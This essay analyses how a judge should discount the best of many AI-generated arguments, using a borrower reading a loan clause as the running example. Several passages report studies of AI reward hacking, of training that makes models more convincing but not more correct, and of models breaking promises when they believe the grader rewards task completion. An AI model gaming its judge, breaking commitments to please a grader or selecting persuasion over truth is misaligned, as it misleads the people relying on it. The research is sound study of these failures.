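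The bar, SR0, can rise a long way. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) reports an SR0 of 0.26 per day for one strategy, based on 545 trials and 139 days of test data. That is about 4 on the usual annual scale, far above anything the strategies achieved.

Gencay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, applied the correction to an AI that invents trading strategies. The system recorded every strategy it tested, so the count didn't depend on anyone's memory or honesty. After 102 trials, the best strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69 on data from 2017 to 2021, compared with 1.15 for buying and holding the shares. The expected maximum was 1.21 and the Deflated Sharpe Ratio was 0.86, so the strategy failed. From 2022 to 2025, its Sharpe ratio was 0.18, compared with 0.60 for buying and holding. Gencay expects the same accounting to work outside finance with other measures of success, but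 has tested it only on trading.

A judge can do the equivalent for arguments by subtracting the average score the best of n candidates gets when the conclusion is wrong, then treating the remainder as the score of a single argument. This average is 1.54 for ten candidates and 2.25 for fifty. The table compares this correction with the full likelihood ratio and the 5% threshold, again with even prior odds.

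| Score and count | Probability of being right, full calculation | Score after subtraction | Probability of being right, after subtraction | 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, best of 10 | 54% | 0.46 | 49% | Reject |
| 2.3, best of 10 | 73% | 0.76 | 56% | Reject |
| 2.0, best of 50 | 0.3% | −0.25 | 32% | Reject |
| 3.5, best of 50 | 94% | 1.25 | 68% | Accept |

Subtraction correctly lowers the score, but by the same amount for every argument. That is far too much for an outstanding argument and, with fifty candidates, far too little for a mediocre one. Subtraction uses only the scores of wrong conclusions, so it can't account for how strongly a mediocre winner counts against its conclusion. A score of 2 is ordinary for the best of fifty candidates for a wrong conclusion. It is strong evidence that the conclusion is wrong because a right conclusion would rarely do so badly, and the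 judge needs F1 to know that.

Finance researchers have noticed part of this problem. According to *On the Boundary of Admission Gates* (2026), Harvey and Liu showed in 2015 that the proper reduction depends on the strategy's own statistics rather than being constant. *Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties* (2019) describes their "haircut", which adjusts the strategy's p-value for the number of trials, then finds the Sharpe ratio that would have produced the adjusted p-value in a single test. With the Šidák formula for the adjustment, the haircut cuts a score of 3.5 to 2.27 and a score of 2 to −0.48 for the best of fifty arguments in the bell-curve example. If the reduced scores are read as scores for single arguments, they give probabilities of 85% and 27%. The first is much closer to the full calculation than subtraction was. The second is still far from 0.3%, because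 the haircut also leaves out F1.

None of these corrections protects against a high score obtained by cheating. Gencay planted a strategy that had access to the next day's returns. It had a Sharpe ratio of 34.7 and passed with a Deflated Sharpe Ratio of 1.00. The nearest equivalent for the borrower is an argument that cites an invented court ruling. It might score so high that the count hardly matters, and she would have to look up the case to catch the invention.

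### Estimating the two curves

The bell curves above are only an illustration. To use the formula on real arguments, someone has to estimate F0 and F1 from cases with known answers. For the borrower, they could take clauses whose meaning lawyers have already settled, have the AI argue for both the right and the wrong readings, and ask people like her how convincing they find the arguments. Having another AI decide which answers are right would be cheaper, but *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), which studied solutions to mathematical problems, found that AI judges underestimated how many of the accepted solutions were wrong.

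Knowing only one of the curves gives limited protection. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) used 100 valid solutions to problems from the Putnam, a mathematics competition for undergraduates, to set thresholds for two AI checkers, aiming for each to reject no more than 5% of valid solutions. One checker looked for specific errors and then voted on how serious they were. On new problems, it rejected 2 of 50 valid solutions and 45 of 58 invalid ones. The other counted how many of 16 AI judgments rejected the whole solution, but its calibrated threshold was more than 16 votes, so it could not reject anything. It met the target for valid solutions but let all 58 invalid ones through.

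The threshold method requires F0 rather than F1, but it depends on the extreme upper tail of F0. With twenty candidates, the threshold is the score that only 0.256% of candidates for wrong conclusions exceed. A sample of 100 such candidates would probably contain none that high, and a sample of 10,000 would contain about 26.

The full likelihood ratio raises F1/F0 to the power n − 1, so small errors in F1/F0 grow quickly with n. If the estimate of F1/F0 is 2% too low, the likelihood ratio is 17% too low with ten candidates and 63% too low with fifty. Suppose the borrower's adviser estimates F1 and F0 at a score of 2 from 100 arguments for right conclusions and 100 for wrong ones. Sampling error then leaves the likelihood ratio uncertain by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction with ten candidates and more than 9 with fifty. Reducing the factor for fifty candidates to 1.25 would take 10,000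 arguments of each kind.

A very high score can count against a conclusion, depending on the shape of the curves at high scores. *Whether or Where?* (2026) shows that if incorrect responses have the heavier upper tail, meaning that very high scores are more common among them, best-of-n converges on incorrect responses as n grows, even if correct ones usually score higher. In the bell-curve example, a single argument with a score of 5 favors the conclusion by 90 to 1. If the scores for wrong conclusions had a standard deviation of 1.5 instead of 1, the same score would count against the conclusion by nearly 8 to 1. Scores for wrong conclusions might spread this widely if an AI that argues for a wrong reading sometimes makes up a perfect precedent.

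A less obvious error comes from pooling claims that differ in how easy they are to argue for. Suppose that candidates for half of the right readings average 1.5 and those for the other half average 0.5, while candidates for wrong readings average 0.5 or −0.5. The overall averages are still 1 and 0. If the best of fifty candidates scores 2, an adviser who pooled all the scores into two curves and applied the formula would give the reading a probability below 0.1% of being right. The correct figure is 20%, because some right readings are hard to argue for and a best score of 2 is much less surprising for them. With ten candidates the correct figure is 49%, close to the 54% in the original example, so this variation matters mainly when the count is high.

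Measuring the best of n directly would be safer. For each clause with a known answer, the AI would write fifty candidates, the selector would pick one as in normal use, and a person would score only that winner. The likelihood ratio for a given score is the share of right conclusions whose winners scored about that much, divided by the same share for wrong conclusions. With 1,000 right and 1,000 wrong readings like those in the last example, about 63 winners for right readings and 223 for wrong ones would score between 1.75 and 2.25. That gives a ratio of 0.28 with a margin of error of about 14%, without raising anything to the 49th power or assuming that all claims are equally easy to argue for.

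The drafts would cost about 80 cents per reading, or $1,600 for all 2,000, at the price of the Anthropic model used earlier and not counting any hidden reasoning. Lawyers to settle the clauses and people to read the winners would cost far more. Someone would also have to repeat the measurement for each count the AI uses, and again whenever the model, the selector or the kind of customer changed.

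## Is the best of many arguments always weaker evidence than a single one?

No, a valid proof is just as valid after a thousand failed attempts as after none. Even when the judge can't check an argument, the best of twenty can be more informative than a single draft, provided she knows the count and raises her standard to match. Selection changes which scores she sees, and the best-of-n scores of right and wrong conclusions are sometimes easier to tell apart than single scores. This is consistent with the likelihood ratio, in which every discarded candidate counted against the conclusion, because that ratio describes what happens to an argument with a given score as n rises.

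### Arguments the judge can check

If an AI proves a theorem on its thousandth attempt and a reader verifies every step, the 999 failures are irrelevant. Stroebl and colleagues distinguish ranking, which picks the best of several candidates, from verification, which checks each candidate separately for correctness. A perfect verifier never accepts a wrong candidate, no matter how many it tests.

Real verifiers make mistakes, and the more often they do, the more the number of candidates matters. If a verifier wrongly accepts a share f of the candidates for a wrong conclusion, the chance that it accepts at least one of n is at most n × f. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* derives the same limit for how much success a system loses because its verifier accepts wrong answers. The table gives the chance that at least one candidate for a wrong conclusion is accepted, assuming independent errors.

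| Checker's false acceptances per candidate | n = 1 | n = 20 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 5% | 64% | about 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 2% | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.002% | 0.1% |

Software that checks formal proofs belongs in the bottom row or below it, so nobody needs to discount a proof it has passed. Most other checkers are much worse. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* analyzes data in which a standard set of software tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. A checker's error rate therefore depends partly on which model wrote the candidates. AI judges of mathematical answers accepted 51% of the wrong ones.

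An argument about a loan agreement is part proof and part rhetoric, since the borrower can check its quotations and citations but not its interpretation. Suppose these checks cut the share of drafts she wrongly accepts from 5% to 0.5%. With twenty drafts, she would then accept a wrong reading at most 9.5% of the time instead of 64%. But if every draft quotes clause 12 accurately and only misinterprets it, the figure stays at 64%.

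When some arguments are conclusive, a longer search helps the judge. Suppose 5% of the drafts for a right reading cite a definition elsewhere in the agreement that settles the question, and no draft for a wrong reading can. One draft has a 5% chance of settling it, and twenty have a 64% chance, with no false acceptances.

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, prove a similar result for an AI that can change its answer from one candidate to the next. If some right answers score higher than any wrong answer can, the accuracy of best-of-n approaches 100% as n grows. Otherwise it approaches

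rπ / (rπ + 1 − π),

where π is the share of the AI's answers that are right, and r is how many times more likely a right answer is than a wrong one to get a score near the very top. If half the answers are right and r is 10, accuracy approaches 91% and no amount of further sampling will raise it.

### Selection can sharpen evidence the judge can't check

*Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) examines whether an evaluator learns more from one random observation or from the highest of several. In its basic model, each observation is the quantity the evaluator wants to know plus random noise, drawn independently each time. The evaluator knows how many observations there were and adjusts for that number.

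In the borrower's case, arguments for right readings might score one point higher on average than arguments for wrong ones, with noise that varies from draft to draft. Showing her the best draft raises the scores on both sides equally, so the gap is still one point. She can offset the rise by requiring a higher score before she accepts a reading. Any remaining effect on the evidence comes from the change in how widely the scores spread, because a one-point gap is easier to see when the scores on each side are close together.

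With normal (bell-curve) noise, the middle 90% of scores spans 3.3 points for single scores but only 1.7 for best-of-20 scores. Exponential noise has a thicker upper tail, where each extra point makes a score 63% rarer, no matter how high it already is. With this noise, the middle 90% spans 2.9 points for single scores and 4.0 for best-of-20 scores.

In general, whether a higher n helps the evaluator depends on F(ε), the probability that the noise is below ε. Di Tillio and colleagues prove that a higher n helps her, across a broad class of decisions, if −log F is logconcave, meaning that the curve log(−log F) bends downward. If −log F is logconvex, the curve bends upward and a higher n harms her.

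The reason is that the noise in the best of n candidates has the distribution F^n, and

log(−log F^n) = log n + log(−log F).

Selection therefore lifts the whole curve by log n without changing its shape. The curve slopes down, so after the lift it reaches any given height further to the right. The best-of-n scores bunch together if the original curve is steeper there and spread out if it is flatter.

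The curve is a straight line only for the Gumbel distribution, F(ε) = exp(−exp(−ε)). In that case, taking the best of n adds log n to every score, which is about 3 points for twenty candidates. A judge who knows the count can subtract those points and have exactly the evidence a single draft would have given her.

The next table shows how often the borrower accepts right readings if she always sets her bar to accept 5% of wrong ones. It also includes Student's t noise with three degrees of freedom, which has an even thicker tail and which the theorem doesn't cover. The distributions have different spreads, so only the changes within each column are meaningful.

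| Candidates (n) | Normal | Gumbel | Exponential | Student's t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 13.0% | 13.6% | 13.4% |
| 5 | 39% | 13.0% | 13.1% | 9.4% |
| 20 | 52% | 13.0% | 13.0% | 7.5% |
| 50 | 61% | 13.0% | 13.0% | 6.7% |

With normal noise and one draft, the bar is 1.64. A draft for a right reading clears it 26% of the time, about five times as often as a draft for a wrong one. With twenty drafts, the Šidák threshold raises the bar to 2.80. Each draft for a right reading then has a 3.6% chance of clearing it, fourteen times the chance for a wrong reading. At least one of twenty drafts for a right reading clears it 52% of the time. With exponential noise, the bar rises from 3.00 to 5.97, but a draft for a right reading is 2.7 times as likely as a draft for a wrong one to clear either bar, so an extremely high score is no better evidence than a fairly high one.

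The loss from exponential noise is small at this strict standard, but it would be larger if the borrower were willing to accept half of all wrong readings. She would then accept every right reading with one draft, but only 86% with twenty. Exponential noise never lowers a score, so a draft for a right reading always scores at least 1, and a score below 1 proves the reading wrong. Selecting the best of twenty drafts makes such low scores rare.

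For very large n, how much the judge learns depends on the hazard rate, f(ε)/(1 − F(ε)), where f is the density of the noise. It measures how quickly the remaining high scores run out. If it grows without limit, as it does for normal noise, Di Tillio and colleagues show that the judge eventually learns the truth. This happens slowly, and the borrower would still miss 14% of right readings with a thousand drafts. If the hazard rate levels off, as it does for exponential noise, what she learns approaches the limited amount she would learn under Gumbel noise.

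All these gains require her to move the bar. Suppose right and wrong readings are equally common, both kinds of mistake are equally bad, and the noise is normally distributed. With one draft, her best bar is 0.5, and she decides correctly 69% of the time. With the best of twenty, she is right 84% of the time if she raises the bar to 2.28. If she leaves it at 0.5, she accepts nearly everything and is right only half the time.

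The same model suggests that asking for the worst draft might be better. With normally distributed noise, if she accepted 5% of wrong readings, the worst of twenty would let her accept 69% of right ones, compared with 52% for the best of twenty. The worst draft shows how weak the case for a reading can get, and even a weak case for a right reading is better than a weak case for a wrong one. This would work only if the AI tried equally hard on every draft. If it knew that the borrower would see the worst, it could avoid taking risks.

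### Scores that reach a ceiling

People usually judge arguments on a bounded scale. A borrower might rate them from A to D, and once one has earned an A, she can't record that another is better. Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, analyze this case as the basis for a laboratory experiment. A sender draws n letters at random and can show one to a receiver. If the claim is true, the letters A, B, C and D have probabilities of 45%, 25%, 20% and 10%. If it is false, the probabilities are reversed to 10%, 20%, 25% and 45%. The last column of the table gives the correlation between the truth and the estimate of a receiver who knows n and reasons correctly.

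| Letters drawn (n) | False claims that show an A | True claims that show an A | Probability of truth after an A | Probability of truth after a B | Correlation with the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 45% | 82% | 56% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 34% | 91% | 73% | 17% | 0.59 |
| 10 | 65% | 99.7% | 60% | 0.8% | 0.45 |
| 50 | 99.5% | about 100% | 50% | about 0% | 0.05 |

Farina and colleagues identify two opposing effects. In the imitation effect, false claims increasingly show an A too, so an A becomes weaker evidence for a claim. In the revelation effect, anything below an A becomes stronger evidence against the claim, because a true claim would probably have produced something better. With four letters, a B already counts against the claim. Up to four letters, the revelation effect is stronger, and the receiver learns more than from a single letter. Beyond four, too few claims show a low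 letter for the revelation effect to matter much. By fifty, almost every claim shows an A, and the receiver can do little better than guess.

A judge who can only accept or reject has the coarsest possible scale. Suppose single drafts again convince the borrower 60% of the time for right readings and 20% for wrong ones, and both kinds of reading are equally likely. She then decides correctly 70% of the time with one draft, 74% with two, 66% with five and 51% with twenty. Knowing the number of drafts doesn't improve her decisions, because her scale has no stricter threshold she could use instead.

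A maximum score isn't always harmful. If right readings can reach scores that wrong ones can't, a long search will eventually find such a score and show which reading is right. The problem requires that right and wrong readings can reach the same maximum and that the scale is coarse, since a judge who could see tiny differences just below the maximum might still learn from them. Di Tillio and colleagues give an example of a continuous score with a shared maximum in which selection makes no difference.

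### Whether AI arguments fit the model

The favorable result for normal noise assumes that each draft's noise is independent. But some wrong readings of a contract sound right to a non-lawyer in almost any wording, so generating twenty drafts doesn't remove the error. Di Tillio and colleagues show that when all candidates share an error, the evaluator can learn only the sum of the truth and that error. Suppose the shared error is as large as the noise in each draft, and both are normal. With one draft, the borrower accepts 17% of right readings at the 5% standard. Even an unlimited number of drafts can't raise this above 26%, whereas with independent noise alone it would approach 100%.

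The selector can also find a weakness in the judge that only some drafts exploit. Suppose one draft in twenty uses a trick that would convince the borrower of anything, such as a confident reference to "settled banking practice". The best of a hundred drafts will then almost certainly contain the trick, whether the reading is right or wrong, so the score won't help her tell which it is. Such shared weaknesses are common among AI judges. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* reports that a third of 11,015 wrong answers to math problems convinced at least six of eight AI judges.

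Di Tillio and colleagues extend their result to a selector that ranks candidates by a score related to the judge's but not identical to it. If the judge's remaining noise is well behaved, the same condition, applied to the selector's noise, determines whether selection helps or harms. The extension covers a company's scoring model that predicts customers' reactions imperfectly, but not one that has learned a trick that works only for wrong readings.

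Nobody seems to have measured how thick the tail of the noise is in people's reactions to AI arguments. The nearest evidence comes from reward models that choose among answers of differing correctness. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that selecting for higher scores keeps improving the answers if the error is independent of quality and has a thin enough tail. *Whether or Where?* finds that the improvement levels off with thicker tails, and that with very thick ones the chosen answer is no better than a random one. The top-scoring eighth of answers was worse than average in only six of 65 pairings of a reward model with a task, all six on the same set of programming problems.

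This is mildly reassuring, but small changes can reverse the result. In *Whether or Where?*, one reward model chose mathematical answers best from sets of 64 when given each question with its answer. When given only the answers, in a different format, it did best with sets of four, and its share of correct choices fell by six points between four candidates and 256. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, the top-scoring answer was right 86–93% of the time on one set of mathematical problems, compared with about 81% when using AI judges. On a set of difficult science questions, the top-scoring answer was right only 43% of the time, compared with 46–49% for a single call to an AI judge.

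Tests with a few candidates can't rule out a reversal with many. Dorner and colleagues prove that accuracy with few candidates is compatible with almost any accuracy with many. In one of their examples, two checkers performed almost identically up to three candidates and then diverged. A flaw that affects only the top 1% of scores has at most a 5% chance of affecting a best-of-5 choice, but a 63% chance with a hundred candidates. A company that tested its assistant with five drafts per claim would learn little about what happens when the assistant generates a hundred.

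The judge also needs to know n. Di Tillio and colleagues find that a little uncertainty about n does little harm and a lot tends to harm the judge, but they leave the general case open. With Gumbel noise, any uncertainty about n makes her worse off, because selection gave her no benefit to offset it. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) more realistically assumes that only the sender knows how much data there was.

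The cost of a wrong count is easy to calculate when the drafts are independent. If the borrower sets her bar to accept 5% of wrong readings for a stated count of m, and the true count is n, she accepts

1 − 0.95^(n/m)

of them, whatever the shape of the noise. If the label reads "best of 5" and the AI wrote fifty drafts, she accepts 40% of wrong readings.

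## What has to be counted?

The count has to include every attempt that could have changed which argument the borrower reads, and she also needs to know how the company made those attempts. Suppose two companies both truthfully report five candidates. The first always writes five and shows the best, so its argument makes the AI's reading of clause 12 somewhat more likely to be right. The second stopped at the first draft that passed a check, which means four failed, so its argument suggests that the reading is probably wrong.

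### Stopping at the first success

Take the borrower who can only accept or reject, and whom a single draft convinces 60% of the time for a right reading and 20% for a wrong one. The AI now writes one draft at a time, tests each on a selector that reacts as she would, and shows her the first that passes. If the nth draft is the first to pass, n − 1 drafts have failed. With a1 and a0 as the pass rates for right and wrong readings,

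likelihood ratio = (a1/a0) × ((1 − a1)/(1 − a0))^(n−1).

The first bracket is the likelihood ratio for one convincing draft. Each failed draft then halves the ratio, because drafts for right readings fail 40% of the time and drafts for wrong readings fail 80% of the time. The table assumes even prior odds and compares this rule with one that fixes the number of drafts in advance.

| Reported count | Likelihood ratio, stopping at first success | Probability of being right | Likelihood ratio, fixed count | Probability of being right |
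|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 75% | 3.0 | 75% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 60% | 2.3 | 70% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 43% | 1.9 | 66% |
| 5 | 0.19 | 16% | 1.5 | 60% |
| 10 | 0.006 | 0.6% | 1.1 | 53% |

With a fixed count, the ratio never falls below 1. With early stopping, a count of five means the first four drafts failed, so the count is evidence about the reading. A limit on the number of attempts makes no difference once the judge knows which attempt succeeded. But if the label gives only the limit, such as "up to 20 drafts", the ratio is 1.01, and she can't tell a reading that passed on the first draft from one that passed only on the twentieth.

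When the AI stops at the first draft that scores above a passing mark, a judge who scores arguments needs to know that mark as well as the number of drafts. She can then infer that every discarded draft scored below the mark, whereas with a fixed number of drafts she knows only that they scored below the winner. Because the mark is lower than the winner's score, the discarded drafts are stronger evidence against the winner when the AI stops early. In the bell-curve example, a winning draft that scores 3.5 is 95% likely to be right if it is the best of a fixed ten, but 84% likely if it is the tenth draft and the first to score above 2. With fifty drafts, the probabilities are 94% and 1.3%.

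### Near-duplicates

When drafts resemble each other, a company can replace n with an effective count, the number of independent drafts that would have led the judge to accept wrong claims at the same rate. In the earlier example, where only one wrong claim in ten could be made convincing, the judge accepted 10% of wrong claims after twenty drafts each. Independent drafts with the same 5% average success rate would reach 10% after about two drafts, so the effective count was about two.

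A company could estimate this number from wrong readings that lawyers have already settled. It would measure the share of single drafts that convince people, a, and the share of sets of n drafts in which at least one does, b. Then

effective count = log(1 − b) / log(1 − a).

This calculation inverts the Šidák correction. Geneticists use it because neighboring genetic variants give overlapping test results. *Efficient and powerful familywise error control in genome-wide association studies* (2016) notes that the effective number of tests depends on the threshold, and that most methods in the field estimate this number from correlations alone, with no proof that they control false positives.

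*When More Sampling Hurts* uses a different formula, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between attempts. The result never exceeds 1/ρ. The formula is exact for an average, but the borrower sees a maximum. Suppose half of the variation in the scores for wrong readings is common to all drafts for the same reading, so ρ is 0.5. Under the formula, twenty drafts count as 1.9 independent ones. But if a single draft has a 5% chance of clearing a bar, the chance that at least one of the twenty clears it is 34%, the same as for eight independent drafts. If a single draft's chance is 0.256%, the effective count is thirteen.

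Duplicates can be common even when the software draws every sample independently. *When More Sampling Hurts* analyzes 256 answers from a small Llama model to each of 500 math problems, and finds that a problem's 256 answers typically included only about thirteen distinct ones.

Comparing the drafts' texts would take less work than testing them on people. *The Vendi Score* (2022) proposes an effective number of dissimilar items, and *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) explains how to calculate it from a table of pairwise similarities. Two drafts with a similarity of 0.9 count as about 1.2 drafts. But similar texts can have very different effects. Two drafts might be identical except that one cites an invented court ruling, and that ruling might be what convinces the borrower.

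### Revisions and hidden drafts

An AI that learns why a draft failed can achieve more with its next attempt than it would by starting again. In *Seq@K*, Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models up to five attempts at 28 tasks that required specialist reasoning. Independent attempts solved at most about 14% of the tasks, while Anthropic's Opus 4.7 solved 50% when it received a critique after each failure. If every task were equally hard, a model that solved 14% with five independent attempts would need about 23 to solve half. Counting only the number of attempts can therefore understate the search, because five attempts with critiques may be equivalent to 23 or more independent ones.

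The gain depends on the feedback. Critiques helped more in that study when the critic could see the grading criteria, and some models resubmitted the same answer unchanged. In *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), models did worse on competition math when they revised using only their own review than when they sampled independently. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports the opposite for a search that ran experiments. GPT-5 proposed ideas for training a small language model, and from the second round on, building on earlier results beat best-of-n with the same number of ideas.

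The evidence on whether revision makes writing more persuasive is mixed. Removing the revision step from *ARGUS* (2026), a system that plans arguments around an audience's beliefs, lowered its win rate more than removing any other part tested. But Khan and colleagues found that models were less persuasive when they revised in response to critiques than when they used best-of-n. They suggest that writing a useful critique is harder than recognizing a good argument. Revision can also fit the text to one judge. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), an AI judge kept giving high scores to essays revised with its feedback, while human scores fell in the last round. The effect was weaker with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5.

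Revision also changes the calculation for early stopping, because the second draft no longer has the same chance of passing as the first. Suppose feedback raises the pass rate to 80% for right readings and 50% for wrong ones. A success on the second draft then has a likelihood ratio of

(0.4 × 0.8) / (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.8,

instead of 1.5 for independent drafts. The borrower would need to know what feedback the AI received, and how much such feedback usually helps each kind of reading.

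Some drafts never become outputs. Many models reason at length before they answer, and a model can try an argument in that reasoning and discard it as weak. Khan and colleagues gave their models a scratchpad that the judge couldn't see. The 5,000 tokens of reasoning in the earlier cost estimate leave room for a dozen full drafts. A company could report the number of reasoning tokens, but this is only a rough guide to the number of drafts, since a model can abandon an argument after one sentence or use all 5,000 tokens to read the contract.

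### Choosing the conclusion

So far the AI has argued for a fixed reading of clause 12. It could also draft arguments for several conclusions and present the conclusion that was easiest to defend. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so Khan and colleagues compared debaters by having them argue both sides of each question.

Whether a discarded draft counts depends on what it argued for. If an argument with a score of 2 is the best of twenty drafts for the same reading, that reading is 21% likely to be right in the bell-curve example. If the other nineteen drafts argued for unrelated claims about early repayment, late fees and so on, the figure is 82%, the same as for a single draft, because their low scores are not evidence about clause 12.

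If the discarded drafts argued for rival readings of clause 12, their failure is slight evidence for the winner's reading. But the borrower should also start from lower odds. Suppose the clause has five possible readings, one of them right, and the AI writes one draft for each. If the best draft scores 2, its reading is 57% likely to be right. If the borrower didn't know about the other four readings and started from even odds, she would put that probability at 82%.

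The number of conclusions matters in another way if the company's goal is her signature. Suppose any one of five reassuring claims would persuade her to sign, all five are false, and each has an independent 20% chance of convincing her. The AI then succeeds 67% of the time. By signing, she effectively accepts the joint claim that the agreement is safe, and Rubin says multiple tests need a correction in that situation. So she needs one discount for the claim about clause 12 and another for her decision to sign.

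### Training as uncounted selection

A developer can also select for persuasiveness before the borrower asks anything by training the model on a judge's approval. The model may then write one draft and show it, so n really is 1.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained a Llama 3 model to argue without an opponent for an assigned answer, which was right half the time. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, accepted the model's answer 36% of the time before this training and 50% after it, but did not become more accurate. Its accuracy averaged 68% across the stages of training. These figures imply that the judge accepted about 54% of right answers and 18% of wrong ones before training, and about 68% and 32% after. The likelihood ratio of an acceptance therefore fell from 3.0 to 2.1, although n, the number of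 justifications generated, was 1 throughout.

What the model learned worked best on that judge. Its success with that judge at different stages of training correlated only 0.51 with its success with an untrained GPT-4o judge, compared with 0.98 for models trained to debate an opponent.

Zhou (2026) found a larger effect in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*. A small Qwen model answered school math problems in a format that suppressed its reasoning, judged its own answers and trained on the verdicts. It was right about 20% of the time both before and after training, but acceptance of its wrong answers rose from 65% to 91%, and judges from other model families also accepted more of them. Rewarding correct answers instead did not produce this rise. Selection without training had a similar effect on a programming task, where choosing the best of 16 programs widened the gap between the share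 the judge accepted and the share that worked from 20 points to 59. When the training experiment was repeated with a Gemma model, acceptance rose in only three of five runs, so the borrower couldn't tell how much selection had taken place even from a full description of the training method.

Training can also make a model's behavior depend on what it believes the grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They trained copies of each version on invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and company leaders who preferred honesty, and the other set reversed the two. The copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise. Copies of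 an early version broke it 40% of the time if they had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% if they had learned that it rewarded honesty. For a late version, the rates were 87% and 9%. In 14 evaluations of coding-style preferences, the gap between the two sets of copies also grew on average during the run. None of these tests measured persuasion, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. Still, if a model has learned to write what its grader rewards, and the grader rewarded arguments that convinced customers, even its first draft has been selected for being convincing.

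#### Converting training into a count

One possible conversion uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a new way of producing text has moved from the original model. It is the average, over the new outputs, of the logarithm of how many times more probable they have become. For best-of-n,

KL divergence ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n.

The limit on divergence is 2.05 for twenty candidates and 3.6 for a hundred. Solving the formula for n gives the smallest number of candidates with which best-of-n could shift a model's output as far as training has. A trained model with a divergence of 10 would correspond to at least 60,000 candidates.

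That number is not a usable discount. The formula is only an upper bound, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, though researchers had often treated it as exact. It is nearly exact when every possible output is very improbable, which is plausible for long arguments and moderate n. It overstates the divergence when there are few possible outputs. With two equally likely outputs, the divergence never exceeds 0.69, however many candidates the model generates.

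A larger problem is that reinforcement learning needs far more divergence than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reported this and concluded that divergence is an inadequate measure of optimization. The 60,000 is therefore probably much too high. Divergence also doesn't measure the direction of a change. Training a model to answer in French would produce a large divergence without making the model more persuasive. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives a small numerical example in which a change with a divergence of 0.013 exploits a judge's error more than one with a divergence of 0.280.

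Acceptance rates give a more believable conversion. In the experiment by Arnesen and colleagues, showing the better of two independent drafts from the original model would have raised acceptance of wrong answers from 18% to 33%, about as much as training did. But it would also have raised acceptance of right answers to 79%, compared with 68% after training, so even with acceptance rates, no single n reproduces both effects of training.

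Measuring the acceptance rates, or the score curves, on the trained model is better than adjusting n. If a1 and a0 come from the model that wrote the borrower's argument, they already include the effect of its training, and n = 1 is correct. She makes an error if she instead judges the argument by her experience of people or of an earlier model. The rates or curves also need to be measured with the prompt that was used, since a prompt can change them too. Wahi describes a revised prompt that adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary and thereby raised the share of explanations the judge accepted from 23.1% to 80.0%, although the system identified defects no more precisely than before.

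### A minimal disclosure record

A record that lets someone calculate the discount needs five items.

| Item | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Conclusions tried | The starting odds, and whether a discarded draft counts against the conclusion, for it or not at all |
| Prompt, with the model version | The choice of acceptance rates or score curves, which include the effects of training and prompt revision |
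| Stopping rule, with any passing mark | The choice between the fixed-count and first-success formulas |
| Selector | Whether the discarded drafts would also have scored lower with the judge |
| All candidates with scores, in order, with any feedback | The count, the effective count and any adjustment for revisions |

The last item is by far the most informative. If the candidates are independent and the scores reflect the judge's own reactions, the likelihood ratio is the product of f1(s)/f0(s) over all the candidates. The stopping rule and the selector no longer affect the calculation, because both depended only on scores that are now visible. In the bell-curve example, where the best of twenty scores is 2, the probability falls from 21% to 2% if the record shows that the twenty scores averaged 0.3, and rises to 98% if they averaged 0.7. These probabilities are too extreme if the drafts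 share an error, and revised drafts need their own curves.

The other items still matter when the scores are missing or come from a selector that reacts differently from the borrower. Proving the record is complete is a separate problem, and abandoned ideas in hidden reasoning are the hardest to include. Twenty drafts of 300 words come to 6,000 words, so the borrower would also need software to turn the record into a single probability.

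## Do judges discount enough when they are told the count?

Judges usually discount too little, even when they are told the count. In the experiment closest to the borrower's situation, people who knew how much evidence the other side could choose from lowered their estimates by about two-thirds of the right amount. Unlike the borrower, they also knew how common each piece of evidence was on either side and had practiced with feedback. People do much better when they can see the missing evidence or when there is no selection to correct for, which is a reason to let software do the discounting.

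### Discounting a letter from an urn

The model with letters from A to D comes from an experiment that Farina and colleagues ran in 2023 with 414 students at Columbia and New York University. Each student played 30 rounds as either a sender or a receiver. In each round, an urn was equally likely to be red or yellow. The sender saw its color and the letters on n balls drawn from it, and could show the receiver one letter or, in other sessions, up to three. The receiver then estimated the probability that the urn was red. Receivers earned more for accurate estimates, while senders earned more for higher estimates, whatever the urn's color. Senders could hide letters but not invent them. Both players knew n, how many letters the sender could show, and what the urns contained.

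If the sender always shows the best letter, the correct guess after an A is 82% with one ball, 60% with ten and 50% with fifty, as in the earlier table. The receivers' average guess was 82% with one ball, which was correct, and 64% with fifty. They understood that the A meant less with fifty balls, but they still treated it as evidence, when it would be almost worthless from a sender who always shows the best letter.

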